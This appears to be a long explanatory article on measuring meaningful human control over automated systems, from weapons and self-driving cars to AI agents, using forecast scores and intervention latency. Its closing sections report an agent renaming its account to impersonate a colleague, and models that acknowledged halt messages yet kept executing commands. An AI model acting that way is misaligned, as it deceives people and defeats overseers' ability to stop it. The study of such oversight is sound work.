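# Measuring meaningful human control as a matter of degree

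## What meaningful human control means, and what the usual labels leave out

Meaningful human control is enough control over an automated system for people to steer what it does and answer for it, though definitions differ. The term began in the debate over autonomous weapons, and people now apply it to self-driving cars, medical software and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little direction). Organisations usually record this control by labelling the human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". The alternative is to measure how much control a person has, on the view that it is a matter of degree and can change within minutes.

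### Where the term came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal limits to weapons. The paper responded to a minister's promise to the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that it would be a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without a human authorising the shot, and that this could be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 objected that "human control" on its own excludes almost nothing, because some human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. It therefore asked for *meaningful* control over each individual attack. This required that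 the operator and planners have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects, that a person start the attack by a positive action, and that the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 (2015) later said more bluntly that control has to amount to more than pressing a button when a computer indicates it. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats, based the idea on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a human who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that nearly everything between those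 two points remained undecided. They wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs a collective definition.

That openness probably helped the phrase spread. The Australian Army Research Centre names Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as strong supporters of human control over individual attacks at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons. It also lists the worries that made the notion attractive: nobody may be accountable when a complex weapon behaves unpredictably, people would hand machines moral responsibility for killing, and machines cannot make the qualitative judgements that the laws of war require. But UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some meant control over a weapon system, others over its critical functions, and others over a single attack. *Moving Beyond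 Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) still found no universally accepted definition. Military interest has nevertheless continued, and GovConExec reported a new NATO study of the subject in January 2026.

By then the term had long been used outside the debate about weapons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, applied it to cars that a human and an automated system take turns driving. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, cite work on truck platoons, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation, and examine their own case of software that scores job candidates from video interviews. These settings usually involve no "attack". A car makes a continuous stream of small adjustments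 and a hiring system sorts a list, so anyone who borrows the term from weapons campaigners has to decide again what the human is supposed to control.

### In, on and out of the loop

The standard definitions of the labels also come from the weapons debate. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished weapons that select targets and deliver force only on a human command (in the loop), weapons that do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and weapons that need no human input (out of the loop). When the labels are applied to other systems, a human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and a human out of the loop does neither. Usage varies a little. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US Defense Department's 2012 directive calls on-the-loop weapons "human-supervised" and counts them as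 a kind of autonomous weapon. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results.

Practitioners still think in these terms. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found near-universal agreement that a human in the loop is the current default, and a widespread expectation that the human will move onto the loop. One interviewee, discussing the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. The labels have no increments, so they can't describe this gradual change.

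The labels do usefully indicate what the system does by default when the human does nothing. It waits if the human is in the loop and goes ahead if the human is on the loop. But the labels don't indicate what the human is able to do.

Suppose two welfare offices use the same software to propose whose payments to stop, and no payment stops until a reviewer approves. In the first office, the reviewer has three seconds per case, sees only a name and a risk score, and is not allowed to refuse. In the second, the reviewer has twenty minutes and the full file, knows from training which kinds of case the software tends to get wrong, and may reject the proposal or suspend the software altogether. When the software picks the wrong person, that person's payments stop in the first office and quite possibly continue in the second, though both reviewers are "in the loop".

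Arguably, the hurried reviewer is not really in the loop, because approval that cannot be withheld does not count as approval. Human Rights Watch applied the same reasoning to weapons, counting them as "fully autonomous" when a human was on the loop but supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of it. Its report quotes the robotics writer Peter W. Singer on C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, whose operator has half a second to overrule the machine. The reclassification seems right, but it requires judging how limited is too limited. That judgement depends on how much time the operator has, what information they have and what they have the power to do, and once we know those things, the label adds nothing.

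The Israeli military's use of Lavender, a system that recommends people as targets in Gaza, is a real dispute of this shape. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) relates the allegation of intelligence sources that analysts spent about 20 seconds on a recommendation and served only as a "rubber stamp". +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* adds that officers gave these approvals despite knowing that the system misidentifies people. The military's answer, as The Conversation quotes it, is that analysts must conduct independent examinations to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. A human stands in the loop on either account. The disagreement is about what that human did, and a rule that required "a human in the loop" would not help to settle it. (The reply also describes what analysts must do, while the allegation concerns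 what they did, so both could be true.)

Software agents widen the gap. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "human in the loop" now merges several older ideas: the pilot who must prevent harm, the soldier who must authorise force, and the annotator whose feedback trains a model. The user of an agent inherits all of these jobs on top of their own work. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that the human's position determines which errors they can see. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, and someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The presence of an approval button doesn't show whether people detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, how heavy the mental load is, or whether the system recovers. Zhu and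 Cai want evaluators to measure each of these.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) made the most influential attempt to say what "meaningful" adds, in the philosophy paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted a definition that engineers could design for. They began from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both requirements to a larger process that includes the machine, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

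Tracking is the condition that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. "Responds" has a demanding sense here, which they took from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Take a commander who relies on a drone's software to check for children at a target, and let P stand for "children are present". Two things have to hold:

- if P were true, the software would report children;
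- if P were false, it would not.

The drone's behaviour must also respond to the commander's reasons. If the commander would call off the attack because children are present, a report of children has to stop it. If the figures turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander may have reason to act differently, and the drone's behaviour has to be able to change too.

A good test record does not establish any of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A child detector that relied on playgrounds might likewise pass its tests and then fail to detect a child at a roadside.

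Tracing is the condition that an outcome leads back to at least one person who understood both the system and their own responsibility. Suppose the programmers know that the detector fails at dusk but assume that the commander is responsible for deciding when to fly. The commander accepts that responsibility but has had too little training and believes the detector works at any hour. Tracing fails because no single person both understands the system and takes responsibility for it.

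Neither condition requires a person in the loop. A system that nobody watches could satisfy both if it reliably follows the reasons of its designers or the legislature, for example, and if some person understands it and accepts responsibility for the result. A system that acts only when a person presses a button can still fail both. Control in this sense is necessary for good conduct but does not guarantee it. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. The account's proponents accept this uncomfortable consequence.

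The two conditions can be met to different degrees, although as stated they sound like yes-or-no tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that we may need a threshold for "how much" reliability counts as tracking, and they expect it to vary. A care robot, for example, should respond more readily to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. They do not say how to measure this responsiveness, and others' attempts to score the two conditions raise further difficulties.

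### Four components

A more practical approach is to list what a person needs in order to control a machine. Roff and Moyes named four key elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Boardman and Butcher (2019), as paraphrased by Liu and Xu, describe control more briefly as the capacity to make informed choices, in adequate time, that influence a system so as to get a desired result or reduce harm.

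Comparing the two lists suggests four measurable components. Each concerns the operator, the person meant to supervise the system while it runs, whatever their job title.

| Component | What it asks | In Roff and Moyes | In Boardman and Butcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | How well can the operator forecast what the system will do and when it will fail? | Predictable and reliable technology | Part of an informed choice |
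| Time to intervene | Can the operator's action take effect before the harm? | Timely action and intervention | Adequate time |
| Understanding | Can the operator tell a wrong output from a right one? | Transparent technology, accurate information | Informed choices |
| Authority | What may the operator change, and what can they change in practice? | Assumed in "intervention" | Influence on the system |

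The fit is not perfect, since Roff and Moyes hardly mention authority, perhaps because a military audience assumes that somebody can give the order to stop. Authority needs its own row because twenty extra minutes would not help the hurried welfare reviewer if they were not allowed to refuse.

Reliability no longer has a separate place, because it is different from control. A machine that fails one time in ten, but always in fog, may be easier to control than one that fails one time in fifty without any pattern, because the first machine's operator knows when to take over.

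The larger omission is accountability. Roff and Moyes had a good reason to include it, since people who expect to face consequences take more care. But if it were a component, an organisation could raise its score simply by naming somebody to blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that people's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. If they are right, the four components should be assessed before accountability, and they help to show who can fairly be held accountable and for how much.

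Other choices are defensible, such as Zhu and Cai's list, which includes mental load and recovery. Mental load looks more like a cause of poor control than a part of it, since an overloaded operator reacts later and misses more errors, and these effects would show up under time and understanding. Recovery fits partly under authority, as the power to restore a safe state, but some harms can't be reversed whatever powers the operator has.

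### What a graded measure would have to deliver

Replacing the labels with a measure requires at least an order, a scale, a moment in time and a named person.

An ordering lets us say which of two situations involves more control. This is easy for the two welfare reviewers, because the one with twenty minutes is better off on every component that differs. It is harder for the C-RAM operator, who may veto but has half a second, and a clerk who has all day but no power to refuse, because each is ahead on one component and behind on another. Comparing component by component therefore ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. To rank a pair like this one, someone has to decide how many seconds a power of refusal is worth, which data alone can't settle.

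A scale measures how far apart two situations are. Time is easy to measure because seconds have a true zero, but the raw figure can mislead because control depends on the time margin, which is the time available before harm is done minus the time from the first sign of trouble until the operator's action takes effect. If the operator's action takes effect eight seconds after the first sign, a ten-second warning leaves a margin of two seconds and a five-second warning leaves minus three, so halving the warning removes control altogether. Authority is harder to measure. One can often rank an operator's powers (pausing a system is less than shutting it down), but it is unclear what it would mean to have 1.4 times as much authority as somebody else. A single figure such as "0.7 control" has no meaning until someone defines its units.

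A measure of control also needs to specify when it was taken. An organisation typically chooses the label when it designs a system, and the label stays the same while the operator's control changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval in the loop as the strongest arrangement, but also as one that degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" in people who supervise agents, who stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. An average over a shift could look adequate even if control was weak in the minute when the damage happened. The order of events can also determine whether the user has control at all. If an agent takes an irreversible step and only then asks for permission, Zhu and Cai call this notification rather than control, however carefully the user reads the message.

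"Timely" doesn't mean a fixed length of time either. For Roff and Moyes, it can range from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm at stake, so a figure in seconds means little unless we know the deadline that applied at that moment.

Finally, a measure of control has to specify whose control it measures. "The human" in "human in the loop" may be a user, a supervisor, a remote engineer or a whole department, and Roff and Moyes stress that different people act at different points in the process. Scoring them together can show a degree of control that none of them has. In the drone example, a team score would credit the programmers' knowledge of the detector and the commander's power to call off the flight, so the team would seem well placed to prevent a mistake at dusk. Separate scores would show that the commander doesn't know about the danger and that the programmers,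 who do, have no say over the flight.

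## Predictability: can the operator forecast what the system will do?

The commander in the drone example could have kept the aircraft on the ground at dusk, but didn't know that its child detector fails then. The commander lacked predictability, meaning the ability to forecast what the system will do and when it will fail. People also use "predictability" for properties that a system can have in full even when its operator can't forecast anything useful.

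### Three things called predictability

"Predictable" can mean that a system always gives the same output for the same input, or that someone with good records of its past behaviour could forecast what it will do next. It can also mean that this particular operator can forecast it, given their own training and the information on their screen. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, call an AI system predictable to the extent that people can say in advance how it will behave, whether it gets things right or wrong. The definition does not specify who must be able to do this. For control it has to be the operator, because the operator must decide whether to let the system continue.

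A system can respond the same way every time and still leave its operator unable to forecast the outcome. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of an anti-personnel landmine. The mine may detonate every time anything above a certain weight presses on it, but whoever lays it can't know who will set it off, or when. The ICRC therefore distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense (knowing the process by which a system works) from predictability in a broad sense (knowing the outcome that will result). It considers all autonomous weapons unpredictable in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger them at a time and place the user doesn't know.

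Good records help the operator forecast what a system will do only if the operator learns what they show. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a field of research on anticipating how AI systems will perform, describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a simple formula with a single input can forecast either of them. Two more require both inputs, and the last two show no pattern that such formulas can capture. The paper defines unpredictability as the error that remains in the best forecasts possible with the available information and computing power. By that standard, the car that does badly on winding roads is easy to forecast, but a driver who has never noticed the problem can forecast its failures no better than those of a car with no pattern.

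Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude from several UNIDIR studies that predictability is not static or universally measurable, because it depends on the environment and on how well the people involved can understand the system. This is a good reason not to put a single predictability figure on a product's data sheet, but it is still possible to measure how well a specific operator forecasts what a given system will do under stated conditions.

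### Scoring the operator's forecasts

When UNIDIR published Arthur Holland Michel's study of predictability in military AI, its announcement, *Mystery Machines*, noted that it was still unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a suitable threshold. The measuring part has a fairly simple solution, borrowed from weather forecasting:

1. Before the test, someone defines what counts as a failure.
2. They choose cases like those the operator handles at work, which the operator has not seen.
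3. For each case, the operator sees what they would normally see before the system acts, and states the probability that it will fail.
4. The system runs, and someone records a 1 if it failed and a 0 if it did not.

The predictability score depends heavily on how failure is defined. A soldier who lays reliable landmines and forecasts a 1% chance of failure each time will get an excellent score if "failure" means a malfunction, but may have no idea what to forecast if it means that a civilian sets off the mine. The operator must also make the forecast before seeing the output, because anyone who has already seen it is detecting an error rather than forecasting one.

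The Brier score is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities. With $N$ cases, forecasts $p_i$ and outcomes $o_i$, it equals $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Operators can expect the best score when they report the probability they actually believe. If an operator correctly believes that a case has a 60% chance of failing, saying 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while saying 100% gives 0.40.

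Suppose that 10 of 100 cases fail. An operator who knows only this base rate forecasts a 10% chance of failure every time. That forecast is off by 0.9 on the ten failures and by 0.1 on the other ninety cases, which gives a score of 0.09. A second operator, who has noticed a warning sign, forecasts 60% for ten cases, of which six fail, and about 4.4% for the other ninety, of which four fail.

| Forecast | Cases | Failures | Sum of squared errors |
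|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6² = 2.40 |
| 4.4% | 90 | 4 | 4 × 0.956² + 86 × 0.044² ≈ 3.82 |
| All | 100 | 10 | about 6.22 |

Dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of about 0.062. The operator's skill is the proportion by which this improves on the base rate's score of 0.09, which is 1 − 0.062/0.09, or about 0.31. A skill of zero means the operator's forecasts are no better than the base rate, and a negative skill means they are worse.

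A skill of 0.31 is quite useful in practice. If the operator handles the ten suspicious cases by hand, without mistakes, they prevent six of the ten failures. Picking ten cases at random would prevent one on average. Overconfidence reduces skill, however. An operator who sorted the cases the same way but forecast a 95% chance of failure for the suspicious ones and 1% for the rest would score about 0.076, and their skill would fall to 0.16.

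The raw score and the skill measure different things, so it makes sense to report both. If a system almost never fails, anyone who says "almost never" gets a raw score close to zero. Their expectations are accurate, but they don't know which case will go wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a system that always fails is also perfectly predictable, which is another reason to report the failure rate alongside any figure for predictability.

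The amount of repetition and the quality of the data limit how skilled an operator can become. If a system fails at random 30% of the time, a perfect forecaster gets an average Brier score of 0.21, the same as always forecasting the base rate, so no operator can have any skill. When a system's behavior has more of a pattern, a computer model can show how predictable it is. The benchmark *PredictaBoard* (2025) scores "assessor" models that forecast whether a language model will give a valid answer and that may have to do so without seeing its output. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) tries to predict from a single run how consistent a reasoning model's answer would be across repeated runs, or how easily a change to the question would alter it. These forecasts could help to decide which answers to send to a human.

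Comparing such a model's skill with the operator's helps to find the remedy. If the model has a skill of 0.6 and the operator 0.1, training or a warning light might close much of the gap. If neither gets above 0.1, changing the system or restricting where it runs probably makes more sense.

### How well people forecast AI systems

The evidence so far suggests that people are poor at forecasting how well AI systems will perform. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that people in a study by Carlini did only marginally better than chance at forecasting GPT-4's performance. In other studies it cites, people overestimated how well language models would do on the basis of earlier interactions, and their forecasts became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and people might do better or worse with current models.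 Better systems may not be easier to forecast, because people have fewer failures to learn from when a system fails less often.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, ran a more controlled experiment, in which 200 online workers had to forecast whether a program would label restaurant reviews positive or negative. The program adds up a score for each word and makes systematic mistakes with negation, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. Each participant studied 20 examples, half of them labelled wrongly, and then forecast the labels for new sentences. Six groups of 25 people saw a version that always gave the same sentence the same label. These groups differed in the explanation they got (none, a heatmap of the important words or a bar chart with the same information) and in whether they could also test their own sentences. Two more groups got no explanation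 and saw a version with random noise added to the word scores.

The format of the explanation had no significant effect on how many forecasts were correct, but noise clearly reduced the number. In contrast, heatmaps made the program seem more predictable to participants than bar charts did, while noise had no significant effect on how predictable it seemed. The correlation between felt predictability and correct forecasts was only 0.05. In a fuller statistical model that also accounted for trust and other factors, people who found the program more predictable forecast somewhat better, while people who trusted it more forecast worse. Still, an organisation that only asks its operators whether they find a system predictable would learn little about whether they can predict it.

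With 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. It also used a very simple program with an unusually high error rate, and participants named a label without stating a probability, so there is no Brier score to compare. Even so, the conditions favoured the explanations, because they showed the program's actual decision rule, which explanations of a large neural network often can't do. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found a related problem. People who judged answers with an AI's help had worse Brier scores when they saw its arguments (0.376) than when they did not (0.329).

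People did not notice that noise had made the program harder to forecast. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for knowledge of the program. In an earlier study, another 200 people saw a made-up system sort coloured shapes into classes "A" and "B", a task on which they had no prior opinions. Their sense of how predictable the system was did vary with the amount and consistency of the evidence they had. If the explanation is right, it is a problem for professional supervision, since operators usually know the subject well and may forecast what they would do themselves rather than what the system will do.

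Operators need to find out when their forecasts are wrong in order to improve them, and ordinary use may not provide much of this feedback. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the cases where the AI failed, though some may have noticed and said nothing. When the researchers replaced the 2024-era responses with ones from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of those that remained were still invisible in this sense.

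### When the score can be trusted

The test cases have to be new to the operator, or the score will partly measure memory. They also have to include enough failures. The example with 100 cases has only ten. If one of the six failures among the suspicious cases had occurred among the other ninety instead, the same forecasts would have had a skill of 0.19 rather than 0.31. One test of this size is too small to rank two operators whose skill is fairly close.

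As the ICRC notes, a system that works predictably in one environment can become unpredictable when that environment changes. Testers should therefore score each important condition separately, such as day and dusk, or routine and unusual welfare claims. The score can then change with conditions, without a new test. If a commander has a skill of 0.4 by day and zero at dusk, their predictability score falls when the sun sets.

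Predictability needs retesting after a software update, even one that makes the system more reliable. Suppose an update halves the failures in the worked example, from ten to five, but all five now occur in the ninety cases that the operator considers safe. If the operator keeps forecasting as before, they will expect failures in the wrong cases. Their Brier score will rise to 0.083, compared with 0.0475 for someone who forecasts the new base rate for every case, and their skill will be about −0.75.

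The method works worst on rare failures, which are often the ones people most want to control. Suppose one case in 1,000 fails, and an operator gives a 50% chance of failure to four cases, including the one that fails, and 0.1% to all the others. This operator has narrowed the danger from 1,000 cases to four, which could be enough to prevent a disaster. Yet their skill is roughly zero, because the three false alarms cancel out the success. The Brier score penalises false alarms and missed failures equally, so an organisation that fears one much more than the other also needs to look at the flagged cases. Seeing ten failures would take about 10,000 cases, which at a minute per forecast is more than four weeks of full-time work for one operator.

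Testers can save time by adding difficult cases to the sample, provided they tell the operator that failures will be more common than usual. But they can only add difficulties they have thought of. The ICRC makes the same point about simulations, which require knowledge of all the critical scenarios. In war, an opponent is also looking for situations that nobody tested. UNIDIR describes some failures of military systems as "known unknowns", both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. An operator may know that something will eventually go wrong but not when, and often doesn't know the base rate of failures either.

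### Is predictability part of control or its goal?

Some would object to calling predictability a component of control. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) reviews proposals from 2013 to 2021 and identifies five core elements: awareness, weaponeering (fitting the weapon to the target), context control, prediction and accountability. Commanders can work directly on awareness, by learning how a weapon behaves, and on context control, by limiting where and when it operates. Kwik treats prediction as something these two elements make possible. In the paper's published reviews, a referee described as an important proposition of the article that predictability and accountability are goals of meaningful human control rather than facets of it.

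A measure of human control that scores predictability separately may count the same achievement several times. A commander who studies a weapon and confines it to an empty stretch of sea will forecast its effects better as a result, and the measure would give credit for the study, the confinement and the better forecasts. Forecasting is also different from controlling, since a tide table lets people predict the tides but not change them.

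The main reply to Kwik is that operators need forecasts to choose when to deploy a system, just as sailors need them to choose when to leave harbour. The ICRC argues that commanders will struggle to meet their legal obligations if they can't foresee the consequences of activating a weapon. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a "validity envelope", the range of cases in which a system performs well enough and a forecaster can reliably tell that it will. An operator who knows this range can still benefit from a flawed system by deploying it only in those cases.

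The reply shows only that control depends on predictability, which is compatible with Kwik's view that predictability is a goal. It is still better to score the operator's forecasts than hours of training or pages of explanation, which are easy to count but may not improve the forecasts. Giving no separate credit for training and explanation also avoids counting them twice. Kwik's distinction matters more when the operator has no say in when or where the system runs. A good forecast is then useful only if the operator still has time to act on it and is allowed to do so.

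## Time to intervene: can the human act before the harm is done?

An operator who correctly expects a failure can still be too late to prevent it. Whether they succeed depends on how much time they have and on their intervention latency, the time from the first sign of trouble until their action takes effect.

### Where the time goes

The latency has five parts.

| Step | Driver supervising a car | Person supervising an AI agent |
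|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the gap to the car ahead shrinking | Opens an alert or spots an odd line in the log |
| Grasp | Realises that the car is not braking | Works out that the agent is editing the wrong database |
| Decide | Chooses to brake rather than swerve | Chooses to stop the agent rather than correct it |
| Act | Presses the pedal | Clicks "stop" |
| System obeys | The car slows until the gap stops shrinking | The agent's last running process ends |

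The steps can overlap, as when a startled driver brakes before understanding what is wrong. Timing them separately still helps, because most remedies shorten only one or two. Suppose in one incident a supervisor takes 12 seconds to notice an alert, 4 to understand it, 2 to decide and 1 to click "stop", and the agent halts 1 second later. A better stop button could save at most 2 of those 20 seconds, while a louder alert might save 10.

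### The chance of being in time

The operator can act in time if the time margin (the time available minus the latency) is positive. Latency varies between incidents, so comparing the available time with the average latency can mislead. The probability that the margin is positive is a more useful measure.

Suppose an operator's latency $L$ follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 20 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. About two-thirds of responses then take between 12 and 33 seconds, and a few take much longer. If the operator has a window of $W$ seconds, the chance of acting in time is

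$$P(L < W) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln W - \ln 20}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For a 30-second window, $x$ is 0.81 and the chance is about 79%. For a 15-second window, $x$ is −0.58 and the chance is about 28%.

| Window | Average margin | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | −7.7 s | 28% |
| 30 s | 7.3 s | 79% |
| 45 s | 22.3 s | 95% |
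| 60 s | 37.3 s | 99% |

The slow responses raise the average latency to 22.7 seconds. A 30-second window leaves an average margin of 7.3 seconds, but the operator is still late about one time in five.

The best remedy depends on the window, the time available to act. Suppose training makes responses more uniform and halves the log standard deviation to 0.25, but leaves the median at 20 seconds. With a 30-second window, the chance of acting in time rises from 79% to 95%. With a 15-second window, it falls from 28% to about 12%, because success depended on unusually fast responses, which are now rarer. For the 15-second window, the organisation needs to lower the median or get an earlier warning.

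The formula also assumes that the operator always responds eventually. If they miss one sign in ten altogether, the 79% falls to 71%. An average response time leaves out these misses because they have no response time to include.

### How long drivers need

Researchers have studied intervention times closely in cars, especially in conditionally automated driving, where the car drives itself until it reaches a limit and then asks the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. They cite a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. They also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, and they warn that results from simulators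 and real cars can differ substantially.

Takeover times also tend to have a long tail of slow responses, as in the lognormal example. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites work by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent.

Distracting visual tasks lengthen takeover times, while listening tasks leave them about the same as no task at all, according to research cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021). Similarly, a phone conversation changed the mean takeover time by less than 0.4 seconds in an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues tabulate. Going from light to heavy traffic added 0.9 to 1.0 seconds, so the difficulty of the situation may matter more than some distractions.

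Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more warning. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time, and so only 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to the margin. The worked example is therefore too simple, because it uses the same latency for every window. Testers should measure latency with the window that operators will have in practice. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

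### Touching the controls and regaining control

Some experimenters stop timing when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the conscious input. They cite evidence that the time drivers take to get physically ready changes little between situations, perhaps because getting ready is largely a reflex. That time would therefore be a poor measure of whether a difficult situation leaves drivers enough time.

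Even the first conscious input comes before the driver has dealt with the danger. Liang and colleagues compared the takeover times measured in various experiments with the warning times the experimenters recommended. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warnings left them another 6 seconds, so the experimenters thought drivers needed most of the warning time after they had taken over.

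Wang and Zhou recorded what happens in this period on real roads. The cars in their study had assistance systems that control steering and speed while the driver watches the road, so drivers could take over without a request. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The median time to resolve a conflict was about 2.1 seconds, and roughly a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds.

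This does not show that the drivers made things worse, because brakes take time to slow a car and nobody knows what the assistance system would have done if it had stayed on. Most of the cases were probably not near-crashes, since the median minimum time to collision was 8.7 seconds in a wider sample of takeovers behind another vehicle. But a measurement that ends at the handover leaves out a period when the danger is often still growing.

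### When the system is an AI agent

AI agents can take several actions while their supervisor is still reading about the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions in 22 minutes, about one every 13 seconds.

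At that pace, a supervisor with a latency of 20 seconds would let one or two more actions through before the agent stopped. But only two of the 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and stopping it at the fiftieth action would have prevented neither. Assessing the time to intervene therefore requires both the number of actions per minute and a list of the actions that can do damage.

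An operator can stop an irreversible action only before it takes effect, and may not have seen any sign of trouble by then. In that case, the operator has time to intervene only if the agent asks first and waits for the answer. Irreversible actions may be rare enough for this to be practical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). However, Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering, where people can undo many mistakes.

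The same study measured how long Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. If the harm comes at the end of a 45-second stretch, an operator with a median latency of 20 seconds has an even chance of preventing it only if the first sign appears within the first 25 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of stretches and experienced users in about 9%, which suggests that experienced users keep watching even though they approve fewer actions one by one. But Anthropic didn't time these interruptions from the first sign of trouble, so we don't know how many came early enough to prevent harm.

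Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps after the error entered. At one step every 13 seconds, a supervisor would have a little over a minute to intervene, if they or a monitoring program read the log as it grows. These figures are provisional because a language model annotated the runs and no human has systematically checked its work.

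### Stop commands that do not stop everything

An agent may keep working after the operator has told it to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent agents a halt message in the middle of a routine server check. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never stopped in 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the task. When the halt arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials with the same setup, so the result depends on the model. A separate program that shut down the agent's loop when it detected the halt stopped the agent in all 120 trials, across six models. An organisation that relies on asking the agent to stop therefore cannot put a firm upper limit on how long stopping will take.

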